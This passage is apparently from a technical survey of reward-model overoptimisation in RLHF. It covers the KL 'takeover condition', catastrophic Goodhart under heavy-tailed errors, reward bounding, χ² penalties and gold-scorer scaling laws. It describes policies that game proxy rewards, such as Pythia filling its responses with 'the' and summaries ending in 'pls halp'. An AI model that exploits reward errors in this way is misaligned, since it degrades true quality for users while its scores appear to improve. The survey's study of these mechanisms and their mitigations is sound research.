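An inflated score for a rare response does harm only if the optimal policy gives that response noticeable probability. That probability depends on the size of the error, how rare the response is under π_ref, and β.

### The takeover condition

Let S be a spurious region and G a region of good responses, and suppose that the proxy reward is roughly constant within each, at r_S and r_G. Adding up the optimal policy's formula over each region and dividing one total by the other gives

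π*(S)/π*(G) = [π_ref(S)/π_ref(G)]·exp((r_S − r_G)/β).

The spurious region therefore outweighs the good one when

r_S − r_G > β·ln(π_ref(G)/π_ref(S)).

Making S ten times rarer raises the lead it needs by 2.3β points. At β = 0.1, a region a million times rarer than G needs a lead of only 1.4 points, which corresponds to an 80% chance of winning a comparison under the Bradley–Terry model.

The probabilities in the condition are for whole regions. Any exact long answer is extremely improbable, but a region may contain a vast number of variants, and their probabilities add up.

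Suppose π_ref produces an ordinary response about 90% of the time, with a reward of 0, and a good one about 10% of the time, with a reward of 2. One response in a million is spurious, with a proxy reward of 8 and a true reward of −2. For the other two kinds, the proxy and true rewards agree.

| β | Ordinary | Good | Spurious | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | KL from π_ref (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
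| No optimisation | 90% | 10% | 0.0001% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 0.2% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 33% | 64% | 3% | 1.54 | 1.21 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 36% | 58% | 5.38 | −0.45 | 8.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.2% | 3% | 97% | 7.81 | −1.88 | 13.3 |

The true reward peaks at about 1.21 near β = 0.69, when the spurious mass is only 4%. The two regions have equal weight at β = 6/ln(100,000), or 0.52, and by then the policy is already worse than π_ref. The change is abrupt because the odds of S against G contain the factor exp(6/β), which grows 31-fold between β = 0.7 and β = 0.5. Over the same interval the mean proxy reward more than triples, so a developer who watched only the proxy would think the policy had greatly improved. The KL divergence is a more useful warning, rising from 1.2 to 8.0 nats.

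A hard limit on the KL divergence would directly cap the probability that the policy can put on the spurious region. Moving all the probability to a one-in-a-million region requires a divergence of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, and a policy limited to 2 nats can put at most 18% there.

On the same example, best-of-N sampling returns a spurious response whenever one appears among the N draws, because that response has the highest score. The chance of this is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^N, which is 0.01% for N = 100 and 63% for N = 1,000,000. Best-of-100 almost always returns a good response, with a mean true reward of 2.0 at a KL divergence of 2.3 nats. The KL-regularised optimum with the same divergence, at β = 0.61, has 12% of its probability in the spurious region and a mean true reward of 1.1. Raising the spurious score from 8 to 80 would not affect best-of-N, but it would move the KL-regularised crossover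 from β = 0.52 to β = 6.8.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A real reward model makes errors of many sizes, and the larger ones are usually rarer. The factor exp(r/β) increases the weight of large errors, but their low probability under π_ref reduces it. Which effect is stronger depends on how fast the probability of an error falls as its size grows.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as the true reward V plus an error X, and distinguish heavy-tailed from light-tailed distributions. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every decaying exponential, so that e^(ax)·P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every positive a. Power laws and the lognormal are heavy-tailed, while the exponential and normal are light-tailed.

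In their first theorem, they prove that if the reference distribution of a quantity is heavy-tailed, some other distribution has an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. To prove this, they pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t, for some constant c. Values above t then contribute at least c to the mean. The KL divergence is about (c/t)·ln(c/(t·P(X > t))), which shrinks to zero for a heavy tail as t grows.

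With c = 10, the change raises the mean by about 15 for a power-law tail, P(X > t) = 1/t³, and by about 10 for an exponential tail, P(X > t) = e^(−t), whatever the threshold.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL cost, power law (nats) | KL cost, exponential (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the power law, a policy can earn its extra reward with almost no KL divergence by producing an enormously overrated response once in 100,000 attempts. The same strategy always requires about 10 nats of divergence with the exponential tail.

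Another theorem extends the result to language models, which build a response token by token and receive a reward that depends only on the finished text. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy very close to π_ref in KL divergence must also have nearly the same mean true reward. There are then policies with an enormous proxy reward, almost no KL penalty and no improvement in quality. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In their result, the true reward fails to improve but need not fall below its starting level.

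In energy-based terms, a heavy-tailed reward makes the partition function infinite at every β. The penalised objective then has no maximum, and the exponential formula for the optimal policy does not apply. Strictly, a reward cannot be heavy-tailed when response length is limited, so Kwa and colleagues treat a reward as heavy-tailed in practice if a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its actual range and that range is large enough.

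They also planted such an error in a real training run. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward for Pythia, a one-billion-parameter language model, and formed the proxy reward by adding a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. They trained the model with PPO, adjusting β to hold the KL divergence near a target. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" somewhat more often than usual. Later it filled its responses with the word, and the proxy reward passed one billion. The experiment confirms that PPO can find this kind of solution, but not that ordinary reward models contain such errors.

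### Light tails and independence

The corresponding theorem for light tails is more encouraging. If V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the mean true reward under the optimal policy grows without limit as β falls to zero.

The reason is short. The exponential factor splits into exp(V/β)·exp(X/β), and if X is independent of V under π_ref, the second factor is the same on average for responses of every quality. It cancels when Z normalises the policy. The optimal policy therefore has exactly the distribution of true reward that a perfect reward model would have given at the same β. The errors use up some of the KL divergence but do not reduce quality. (This requires Z to be finite at every β. An exponential tail counts as light, but it makes Z infinite once β is small enough, so the tails must fall faster than that.)

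Independence is a strong assumption. The worked example violates it because the error occurs only on bad responses. The policy ends up with a true reward near −2, even though the error is bounded and therefore light-tailed.

A weaker assumption, that errors average zero at every level of quality, is not enough. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the true reward V follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has a variance of 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. As the threshold on proxy reward rises, almost all the responses that pass it are mediocre ones with a large positive error. Their mean true reward levels off at 1 (the paper gives 0) instead of growing without limit.

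Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and quality explains why researchers see overoptimisation even with reward models that appear light-tailed. For example, a reward model that overrates length makes its largest errors on extremely long responses, which are often bad.

The tail of the error distribution still matters when the errors are independent. In a simulation of best-of-N with N up to 65,536, Kwa and colleagues set the standard deviation of the true reward to twice that of the error. With normal errors, the true reward rose steadily with N. With lognormal or Student's t errors, it rose at first but began to fall after a few hundred or a few thousand draws in five of the six combinations they tried.

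### Measuring the tail of a reward model

Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies in practice by scoring 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The scores were approximately normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. They also scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with Starling and a smaller reward model. The smaller model's scores were again roughly normal, but Starling's results were ambiguous.

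A light-tailed total suggests light-tailed errors, but sampling can easily miss the rarest responses. A sample of 16,000 responses has a 1.6% chance of including any from a one-in-a-million region like the one in the worked example.

They therefore also searched for high-scoring strings by repeatedly replacing tokens to raise Starling's score. The best string scored 2.24, while Llama's usual responses averaged −0.33. Its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time and otherwise copied Llama would gain 0.0257 points of reward, with a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats. (The paper's printed calculation subtracts 0.3329 from the string's score, which would make the gain 0.019. The stated gain of 0.0257 is correct only if the base reward is −0.3329.) Restricting Llama to the top-scoring one in 630,000 of its responses would produce the same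 divergence.

The takeover condition also implies that an error on a response this improbable is harmless at ordinary values of β. The string scores 2.57 points higher than ordinary responses, so it would overtake them only at β below 2.57/1,340, or 0.0019. At β = 0.1, it would need a lead of 134 points.

This is reassuring about one string, but the region around it could still be a problem. The string's log-probability is about −10 nats per token, close to what random tokens would give, and many similar strings might share its high score. Their combined probability could be far greater than that of the best string, and the search doesn't estimate it. The search also maximised the score alone, whereas the optimal policy gives the most probability to the string with the highest r + β·ln π_ref. A fairly fluent response with a smaller error could therefore be much more dangerous than the string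 with the largest error.

### Common errors and rare ones

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares scoring errors on rare and common outputs, using a model with five possible outputs so that the results can be calculated exactly. Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, d and e, while proxy B overrates the most common output, a.

| Output | Probability under π_ref | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
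|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With proxy A, the mean true reward of the KL-regularised optimum rises from 0.309 to a peak of 0.666 at β of about 0.17, then falls to 0.398 at β = 0.05, the lowest β in the paper. The takeover condition explains this decline, which happens in stages. Output d scores lower than e, but it is seven times as common and overtakes the best output, c, first, at β = 0.079. Output e passes c at 0.058. At β = 0.05 the policy produces d 47% of the time, e 33% and c 20%. If β fell further, e would pass d at 0.041 and the true reward would approach 0.1. As β falls, a moderately overrated response can thus become the most likely output before a rarer one with a larger error replaces it.

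Best-of-N follows a similar path. It peaks at a true reward of 0.680 when N = 8 and approaches 0.1 for very large N.

Proxy B has no safe range of β. Output a scores higher than c and is already more common, so the right-hand side of the takeover condition is negative and the condition holds from the start. The true reward falls as soon as optimisation begins. Moving all the probability to a produces a KL divergence of only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so a KL penalty offers little protection. Wahi also tested a restricted optimisation, a rough stand-in for editing a prompt, that can shift probability only along one fixed direction. The final true reward was 0.603 under proxy A and 0.042 under proxy B. The result under proxy A was higher because the restricted optimisation could not concentrate probability on e.

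Some reward models overrate apologies and goblins. These errors probably resemble proxy B more than proxy A, at least when π_ref already produces responses containing them fairly often. The coverage of the preference data matters less for these errors, because the score can be wrong even when labellers have seen many examples.

Wahi gives a general limit on what distance can do. If the error r − r_true always lies within an interval of width M, the mean error under a policy π differs from the mean error under π_ref by at most

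M·√(KL(π ‖ π_ref)/2).

The bound is valid but loose. In the worked example, M is 10 and the KL divergence at β = 0.7 is 1.2 nats, so the bound allows the mean error to grow by up to 7.7 points, but it actually grows by 0.34.

A larger KL divergence also doesn't always mean more exploitation. Wahi describes three worthless outputs that are equally likely under π_ref, but the proxy wrongly gives the second a score of 1. A policy with probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 is 0.28 nats from π_ref but produces the second output less often than π_ref does. A policy with probabilities of 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 is only 0.013 nats away and produces it more often.

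### Bounding the reward

The takeover condition suggests two ways to protect a policy without finding the scorer's errors. Developers can limit how far r_S exceeds r_G, or they can replace the KL penalty with a term that more heavily penalizes making a rare response common.

If all proxy rewards lie in an interval of width R, no spurious region can outscore G by more than R, so a region more than e^(R/β) times rarer than G cannot overtake it. Bounding the rewards also makes them light-tailed, which rules out catastrophic Goodhart.

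Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a smooth bound on the reward. Their method, preference as reward (PAR), replaces the score r with σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the probability that the new response would beat the reference. The default version averages this probability over ten reference responses, but using one worked about as well.

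In the worked example, with an ordinary response as the reference, the bounded rewards for ordinary, good and spurious responses are 0.500, 0.881 and 0.9997. The spurious region's lead over good responses shrinks from 6 to 0.119, and its crossover moves from β = 0.52 to β = 0.010. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the lead of good responses over ordinary ones also shrinks. Good responses overtake ordinary ones at β = 0.91 with the raw reward and at β = 0.17 with the bounded one. The useful range of β, between the two crossovers, spans a factor of 1.7 with the raw reward and 17 with the bounded one. At β = 0.03 the bounded reward gives a mean true reward of almost 2.0, while the raw reward gives at most 1.21.

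Because the sigmoid keeps the responses in the same order, it has no effect on best-of-N, and as β approaches zero the policy still concentrates on the spurious region. The sigmoid also shrinks real differences between excellent responses. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. Clipping its reward would remove its incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

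Fu and colleagues tested PAR and several alternatives by training Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with PPO. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 against the model before reinforcement learning, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The last column uses the checkpoint with the highest win rate on a separate test set.

| Reward used in training | After one pass through the data | At the best checkpoint |
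|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around a running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

Bounding the reward prevented a complete collapse, but it did not produce a better model than stopping the ordinary run at the right time. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this and expect reward hacking to appear eventually if training continues long enough. PAR still had a high win rate after two passes, when the rescaled reward had begun to fail. The clipped reward may have failed because its limits follow the running mean and so rise with the policy's scores.

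Other experiments in the paper are consistent with the takeover condition. Lowering the fixed ceiling on the reward reduced hacking, as did raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1. For several of the methods that failed, the win rate began to fall once the proxy reward reached about 6.

However, part of the benefit may come from more stable training rather than from a change in the optimal policy. PPO trains a second network to predict future reward, and Fu and colleagues found that large rewards made this network's training unstable. When they switched to GRPO, a related algorithm without such a network, the raw reward did not lead to hacking in their setting. The collapse under PPO therefore reflects both errors in the reward and instability in the optimiser, and the win rates do not separate their effects.

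### Replacing KL with a χ² penalty

A KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of how much the policy multiplies a response's probability. The χ² divergence,

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½·Σ π_ref(y)·(π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)²,

grows with the square of that multiplier. In the worked example, the KL-regularised optimum at β = 0.5 is 8.0 nats from π_ref, which does not look alarming. Its χ² divergence is about 170,000.

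Dai and Du give a general rule for how the penalty determines the optimal policy. For a penalty of the form Σ π_ref·φ(π/π_ref), the multiplier π/π_ref is the inverse of the derivative φ′, applied to the score after it is rescaled by β and shifted by a constant. This inverse is exponential for KL and linear, cut off at zero, for χ². Under χ², doubling a response's score lead can therefore roughly double its multiplier, but not square it as it can under KL.

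The takeover condition changes accordingly. When S and G hold nearly all the probability between them, S outweighs G if

r_S − r_G > (β/2)·(1/π_ref(S) − 1/π_ref(G)).

The reciprocal of the probability replaces its logarithm, which lowers the crossover in the worked example from β = 0.52 to β = 0.000012.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) build a training method on this idea in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They add the χ² penalty to the KL penalty, with the same β for both, because χ² alone can cut a response's probability to zero, which breaks the derivation of a DPO-style loss. If true rewards lie between 0 and R, the combined penalty limits the multiplier π/π_ref to 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor, compared with about exp(R/β) under KL alone. At β = 0.1 in the worked example, the combined penalty gives good responses more than 99.9% of the probability and the spurious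 region 0.007%, while KL alone gives the spurious region nearly all of it.

The choice of χ² has a statistical basis as well. Suppose the reward model's mean squared error is ε² on responses from π_ref. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean absolute error on responses from another policy is at most

ε·√(1 + 2χ²(π ‖ π_ref)).

A small χ² divergence therefore means that accuracy on the reference policy's responses carries over to the new policy. A small KL divergence does not guarantee this. In the worked example, ε is only 0.01 because the 10-point error is rare, yet the KL-regularised policy at β = 0.5 has a mean error of 5.8 points, which matches the bound.

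Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example of a blind spot. An acceptable answer has probability ½ under π_ref and a reward of ½. Two rare answers each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of labelled pairs. One has a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0. A fourth answer has the remaining probability and a reward of 0. With constant probability, the data contain neither rare answer. They then give no information about which rare answer is better, and training may favour the wrong one.

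If it does, the wrong answer scores ½ point higher than the acceptable one and is n times rarer. By the takeover condition, it takes over when β is below 1/(2·ln n), the same threshold as in the paper. For n = 1,000 the threshold is β = 0.072, where KL regularisation splits the probability evenly between the two answers and the combined penalty gives the wrong one only 0.4%. Raising β under KL avoids the takeover but keeps the policy too close to π_ref. Huang and colleagues prove that, for a more elaborate version of the example, no value of β solves both problems.

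Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. It replaces ln(π/π_ref) in the loss with π/π_ref + ln(π/π_ref), and clips the resulting difference between the two responses. They prove that, with a suitable β, the trained policy is nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well. The proof assumes that both responses in each pair come from π_ref, that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model for the true reward, and that the network can represent the optimal policy. The bound also contains a factor of e^(2R), which is about 22,000 when rewards span five points. The bound does not cover preferences that are themselves mistaken, or pairs whose responses came from another model.

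In an experiment on summarising Reddit posts, Huang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model with each method and had GPT-4o compare the results with a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
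| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

DPO almost completely failed at the lower β, while χPO barely changed. But χPO is regularised more strongly at the same β, because it adds a χ² penalty to DPO's KL penalty, and its policies stayed closer to π_ref in KL divergence. At each method's best setting, the two differed by 0.7 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of either figure. The χ² penalty made results much less sensitive to β and training length, and PAR made them much less sensitive to the stopping point, but neither clearly improved the best model.

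Both remedies rely on the spurious region being rare, so they do little about errors on common responses. Proxy B in the five-output model already has bounded scores, and moving all the probability to the output it overrates gives a χ² divergence of only 0.5.

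## Reinforcement learning as an unconverged sampler

A wrongly scored region can dominate the optimal policy π*, but a training run may never reach π*. It starts at π_ref, learns only from responses it has sampled, and stops after a limited number of updates. A short Markov chain also starts somewhere familiar and stops early, and its samples can look good even when the energy is wrong. Korbak and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as approximate inference, but the comparison with non-convergent chains is an inference from the two literatures.

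### Fitting a policy from its own samples

Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, draw responses from the current policy π_θ and change the weights to make the better ones more probable. For the penalised objective, the average update follows

∂J/∂θ = mean of A(y)·∂ln π_θ(y)/∂θ over responses drawn from π_θ,

where A(y) = r(y) − β·ln(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) − b. The constant b reduces noise and does not affect the average. Choosing b = β·ln Z and substituting the formula for π* gives

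A(y) = β·ln(π*(y)/π_θ(y)).

Training therefore raises the probability of a sampled response if the policy produces it less often than π* would, and lowers it if more often. This fits the policy to π* without needing any samples from π*.

A response that the policy never draws contributes nothing to the update. In the earlier example, π_ref gives an ordinary response 90% of the time, a good one 10% of the time and a spurious one once in a million. At β = 0.5, π* gives the spurious response a probability of 58%. If the policy draws it at the start of training, A is 6.6, compared with 0.64 for a good response. But the policy draws good responses 100,000 times as often, so they contribute about 10,000 times as much to the average update.

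A run that draws 100,000 responses from π_ref has a 90% chance of never drawing the spurious one. If training never samples it, and no other update raises its probability, the policy settles at 86% good responses and 14% ordinary ones. This policy fails to maximise the penalised objective, reaching 0.93 when 1.36 is possible. It is still better for users than π*, because its mean true reward is 1.72, while that of π* is −0.45.

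Training can also reach a rare region gradually if the responses along the way score progressively higher, as it did when Kwa and colleagues added a bonus for the word "the". A region with no such path is like one behind a high energy barrier, which a Markov chain rarely crosses.

### How far the comparison goes

| | Short Markov chain | Reinforcement-learning run |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The distribution defined by the energy | π*, defined by r, β and π_ref |
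| Start | Noise or a data point | π_ref |
| What moves | A single point | The policy's weights, and so its whole distribution |
| One step | A small change to the current point | An update from a batch of complete responses |
| What it tends to miss | Regions behind high barriers | Responses it is very unlikely to draw |
| With unlimited time | Samples from the target | The best fit the network can represent, or a local optimum |
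| Effect on the scorer | Training adjusts the energy to the chain's samples | None while the reward model is frozen |

Unlike a chain, a policy retains what it finds in its weights. Suppose developers train on 10,000 prompts with 100 draws each, and each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of producing that prompt's version of a spurious response. The run then has a 63% chance of finding at least one. With independent chains, a discovery on one prompt would not affect the other 9,999, but a policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so the update that reinforces the discovery can make similar responses more likely on all of them. The over-optimised summaries that ended in "pls halp" fit this pattern, because the same phrase appeared in summaries of unrelated posts. Dai and Du describe the intended benefit of this sharing, which is that fine-tuning does the computation for inference during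 training instead of repeating it for every input.

A language model can draw exact samples from its current distribution, one token at a time, but during reinforcement learning the distribution itself has yet to converge. If the model being tuned is an energy-based model that needs a Markov chain to generate anything, the samples may not have converged either. *Efficient Stochastic Optimisation via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Cuin, Carbone and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, in which short inner chains bias the gradient of the reward objective. It replaces those chains with a population of weighted samples carried over from one update to the next, and reports better results with less computation.

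If the comparison is sound, response quality should rise and then fall as training approaches a bad target. Stopping early should give much of the KL penalty's benefit. A more accurate sampler of the same target may also give worse responses.

However, the reason for expecting a peak differs between the two fields. In short-run experiments on images and Boltzmann machines, samples were best near the chain length used in training because training had fitted the energy to that length. But nobody fits a reward model to the length of a later reinforcement-learning run. A peak is still likely if π_ref writes reasonable responses, the reward model is accurate on responses like them, and π* writes bad ones.

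### Measuring overoptimisation with a gold scorer

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the first careful measurements of this rise and fall. The gold scorer was a reward model with 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses from the initial policy, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-N, and recorded the gold score. Most runs used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters and no explicit KL penalty.

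The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to each as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The constants a and b differ between the methods. The last two columns follow from the formulas.

| Method | Gold reward gained | Peak | Gain back to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | d·(a − b·d) | d = a/(2b) | At 4 times the peak's KL |
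| Reinforcement learning | d·(a − b·ln d) | d = e^(a/b − 1) | At 7.4 times the peak's KL |

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats of KL divergence, and then confirmed it up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats. This successful prediction is stronger evidence for the formula than a fit to all the data would have been. The reinforcement-learning formula is less reliable near zero KL divergence, where its slope is infinite.

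Larger proxies performed better. In reinforcement learning, *a* stayed nearly constant as proxies grew while *b* shrank smoothly, so a larger proxy mostly delayed and softened the decline. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Using 8,000 different comparisons improved on 2,000, but repeating the same 2,000 four times did not.

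Policy size seemed to have little effect on overoptimisation. The larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started with better responses and gained less from optimisation. However, its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. If larger models were much better at finding a proxy's errors, the larger policy's gold score should have peaked earlier. Two policy sizes are too few to settle this, and both models are small by current standards.

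The effect can be uneven for a single prompt. In one best-of-N example, the model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored well on both measures. The gold score rises and falls smoothly only when averaged over many prompts. The tornado answer is grammatical English, unlike the garbled summaries that reinforcement learning produced in the earlier experiment.

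Gao and colleagues considered several explanations for the fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent normal noise, and the gold score is also normal, selection partly favours lucky noise. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average, a fixed fraction of a point in gold score:

variance of gold/(variance of gold + variance of noise).

With equal variances, the fraction is one half. The fraction is always positive, so this kind of noise explains why the gold score lags behind the proxy but not why it falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike the proxy's training data.

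This is close to the idea of a blind spot, but the experiment did not test whether the overrated responses were unfamiliar. Even if every kind of response appeared in the data, heavy-tailed noise or errors that are largest on bad responses could produce a similar curve.

### How much reward the comparisons can support

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* offers an explanation based on missing information. Its theoretical model gives every possible response an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. With a KL budget of K nats and M comparisons, no method can raise the expected gold reward by more than

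σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. At most 2M responses appear in the comparisons. In this model, the data carry no information about any other response, so choosing one gives only average quality. If pM is 1,000, the bound stops rising at K = 7.6 nats, with a gain of 3.9σ. Raising pM to 100,000 moves that point to 12.2 nats and the gain to 4.9σ. A developer should therefore let the policy move further from π_ref only as the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons grows.

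In this model, quality can decline without any response being specially overrated. A policy that moves from well-tested responses to untested ones loses its gains because the untested ones are only average. However, this mechanism only brings quality back to its starting level. For quality to fall far below that level, as with the garbled summaries, the scorer's errors must favour bad responses.

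The experiment used a gold scorer with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted growth with √(ln M) fitted the peak gold reward very well, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. Growth with ln M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, and slightly better when that proxy's labels were noisy. The data therefore show diminishing returns from extra comparisons but only weakly support the exact formula.

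### Early stopping and the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. Runs with different penalties had the same gold score at the same KL divergence. A larger penalty made the policy stop moving away from its starting point sooner, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. They warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

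Tan and Hong's analysis of an idealised run predicts this equivalence. Without a penalty, their formula gives a temperature of 1/t, so penalised and unpenalised runs pass through the same family of distributions. With β = 0.1, the penalised run's temperature is 0.158 at t = 10 and levels off near 0.1. The unpenalised run reaches 0.1 at t = 10 and 0.033 at t = 30, so stopping it at t = 10 gives the policy that the penalised run approaches.

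The idealised run also predicts that, without a penalty, KL at first grows as ½·Var(r)·t². Gao and colleagues observed roughly quadratic growth with the number of training steps, which is encouraging, although PPO does not follow the ideal path exactly.

PPO clearly departed from that path in two respects. For a given KL divergence, a policy of the exponential form earns the highest possible proxy reward, and best-of-N comes close to this. PPO needed far more KL than best-of-N to reach the same proxy reward, which means much of its movement away from the initial policy did not raise it. Yet when Gao and colleagues compared the two methods by proxy reward, PPO eventually reached a higher peak gold reward.

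Adding the KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL, which brought the policy closer to the exponential form. The penalty did not raise the gold score, so the gap between the two scores widened. This is the experiment's best evidence that approximating the proxy's optimum more accurately need not improve responses. The evidence is indirect, because changing the penalty also changes the course of training.

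Gao and colleagues also found that PPO's limit on the size of each update led to less overoptimisation than the explicit KL penalty, but they could not explain why. One possible explanation, still untested, is that an imperfect optimiser exploits a faulty score less effectively.

The KL penalty still has a practical advantage, because it gives training a point to converge to. But developers need some measure of true reward either way, to choose β or the stopping time.

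### The same curve without a sampler

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO and related methods overoptimise even though they draw no responses during training, which suggests that overoptimisation is not purely a sampling effect. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

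Win rates again rose and then fell as KL increased. With a low β, most of the largest models did best after seeing only a quarter of the data and then deteriorated. The smallest model began to overoptimise almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Correcting for response length did not remove the problem.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted these win rates with about half the error of a quadratic in KL, but their best-of-N formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well. The shape of the curve is therefore not enough to identify the mechanism.

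Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss, which leaves the probabilities of unseen responses poorly constrained. They also used all three methods to train a small recurrent network on a single preference between two sequences. Each method moved substantial probability to sequences outside that pair.

The comparison with short chains still partly holds. Training starts from a reasonable model, improves it, and then continues towards a worse solution, so stopping early helps. But the policy does not search for high-scoring responses here, so such a search cannot explain the decline. A hump-shaped curve is therefore weak evidence for the sampler account, even in reinforcement learning.

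### Sampling the target at inference time

Sampling from π* at inference time, without changing the model's weights, lets us evaluate the target separately from the difficulties of training. Best-of-N is the simplest approximation, but its effective temperature changes with N, so if responses get worse as N grows, the cause may be stronger selection rather than a better approximation of one fixed target.

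*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) introduced Best-of-Poisson, a method that follows π* more closely. It draws one response plus a Poisson-distributed number of others, and keeps the highest-scoring one. If each score is replaced by its percentile under π_ref, the method's KL divergence exceeds that of the exact optimum with the same expected reward by at most 0.007 nats. This bound does not cover raw scores, whose extreme values can influence π* much more.

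In their main experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used a model with 1.4 billion parameters to write 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They trained small proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons from a gold scorer, in some cases with noise added to a quarter of the labels. With some proxies, the gold reward rose and then fell under both best-of-N and best-of-Poisson. With others, any optimisation made the responses worse, so the best choice was to leave the reference policy unchanged. Overoptimisation can therefore occur without policy-gradient training.

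Khalaf and colleagues call the underlying effect a winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. The highest of many imperfect scores is likely to be an overestimate even if the scorer has no blind spot. But this overestimation alone does not make quality fall, as the calculation with normal noise shows.

They also state a theorem that, under these methods, true reward changes direction at most once. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose responses between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles of proxy score are good, as are the top one in a million, and the rest are worthless. Best-of-N then returns a good response 10% of the time for N = 1, 90% for N = 100, 1% for N = 10,000, and almost always for N = 10 million. The conclusion holds if the average true reward changes direction at most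 once as the proxy score rises.

Their condition for the peak is more useful. In soft best-of-N, which picks one of the N responses with probability proportional to exp(r/β), true reward peaks when its covariance with the proxy is zero across the responses the method returns. The same calculation applies to π*. Lowering β slightly increases true reward as long as the current policy's higher-scoring responses also tend to have higher true reward, and decreases it once that relationship reverses. Developers can estimate the covariance by labelling a sample of the policy's responses, although a small sample may miss rare errors.

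### Whether a better sampler gives worse responses

Soft best-of-N also gives a clean test of whether better sampling can do harm, because it converges to π* as N grows with β fixed. The following figures are calculated for the earlier example at β = 0.5.

| Draws N | Chance of returning a spurious response | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.71 |
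| 100,000 | 9% | 1.39 |
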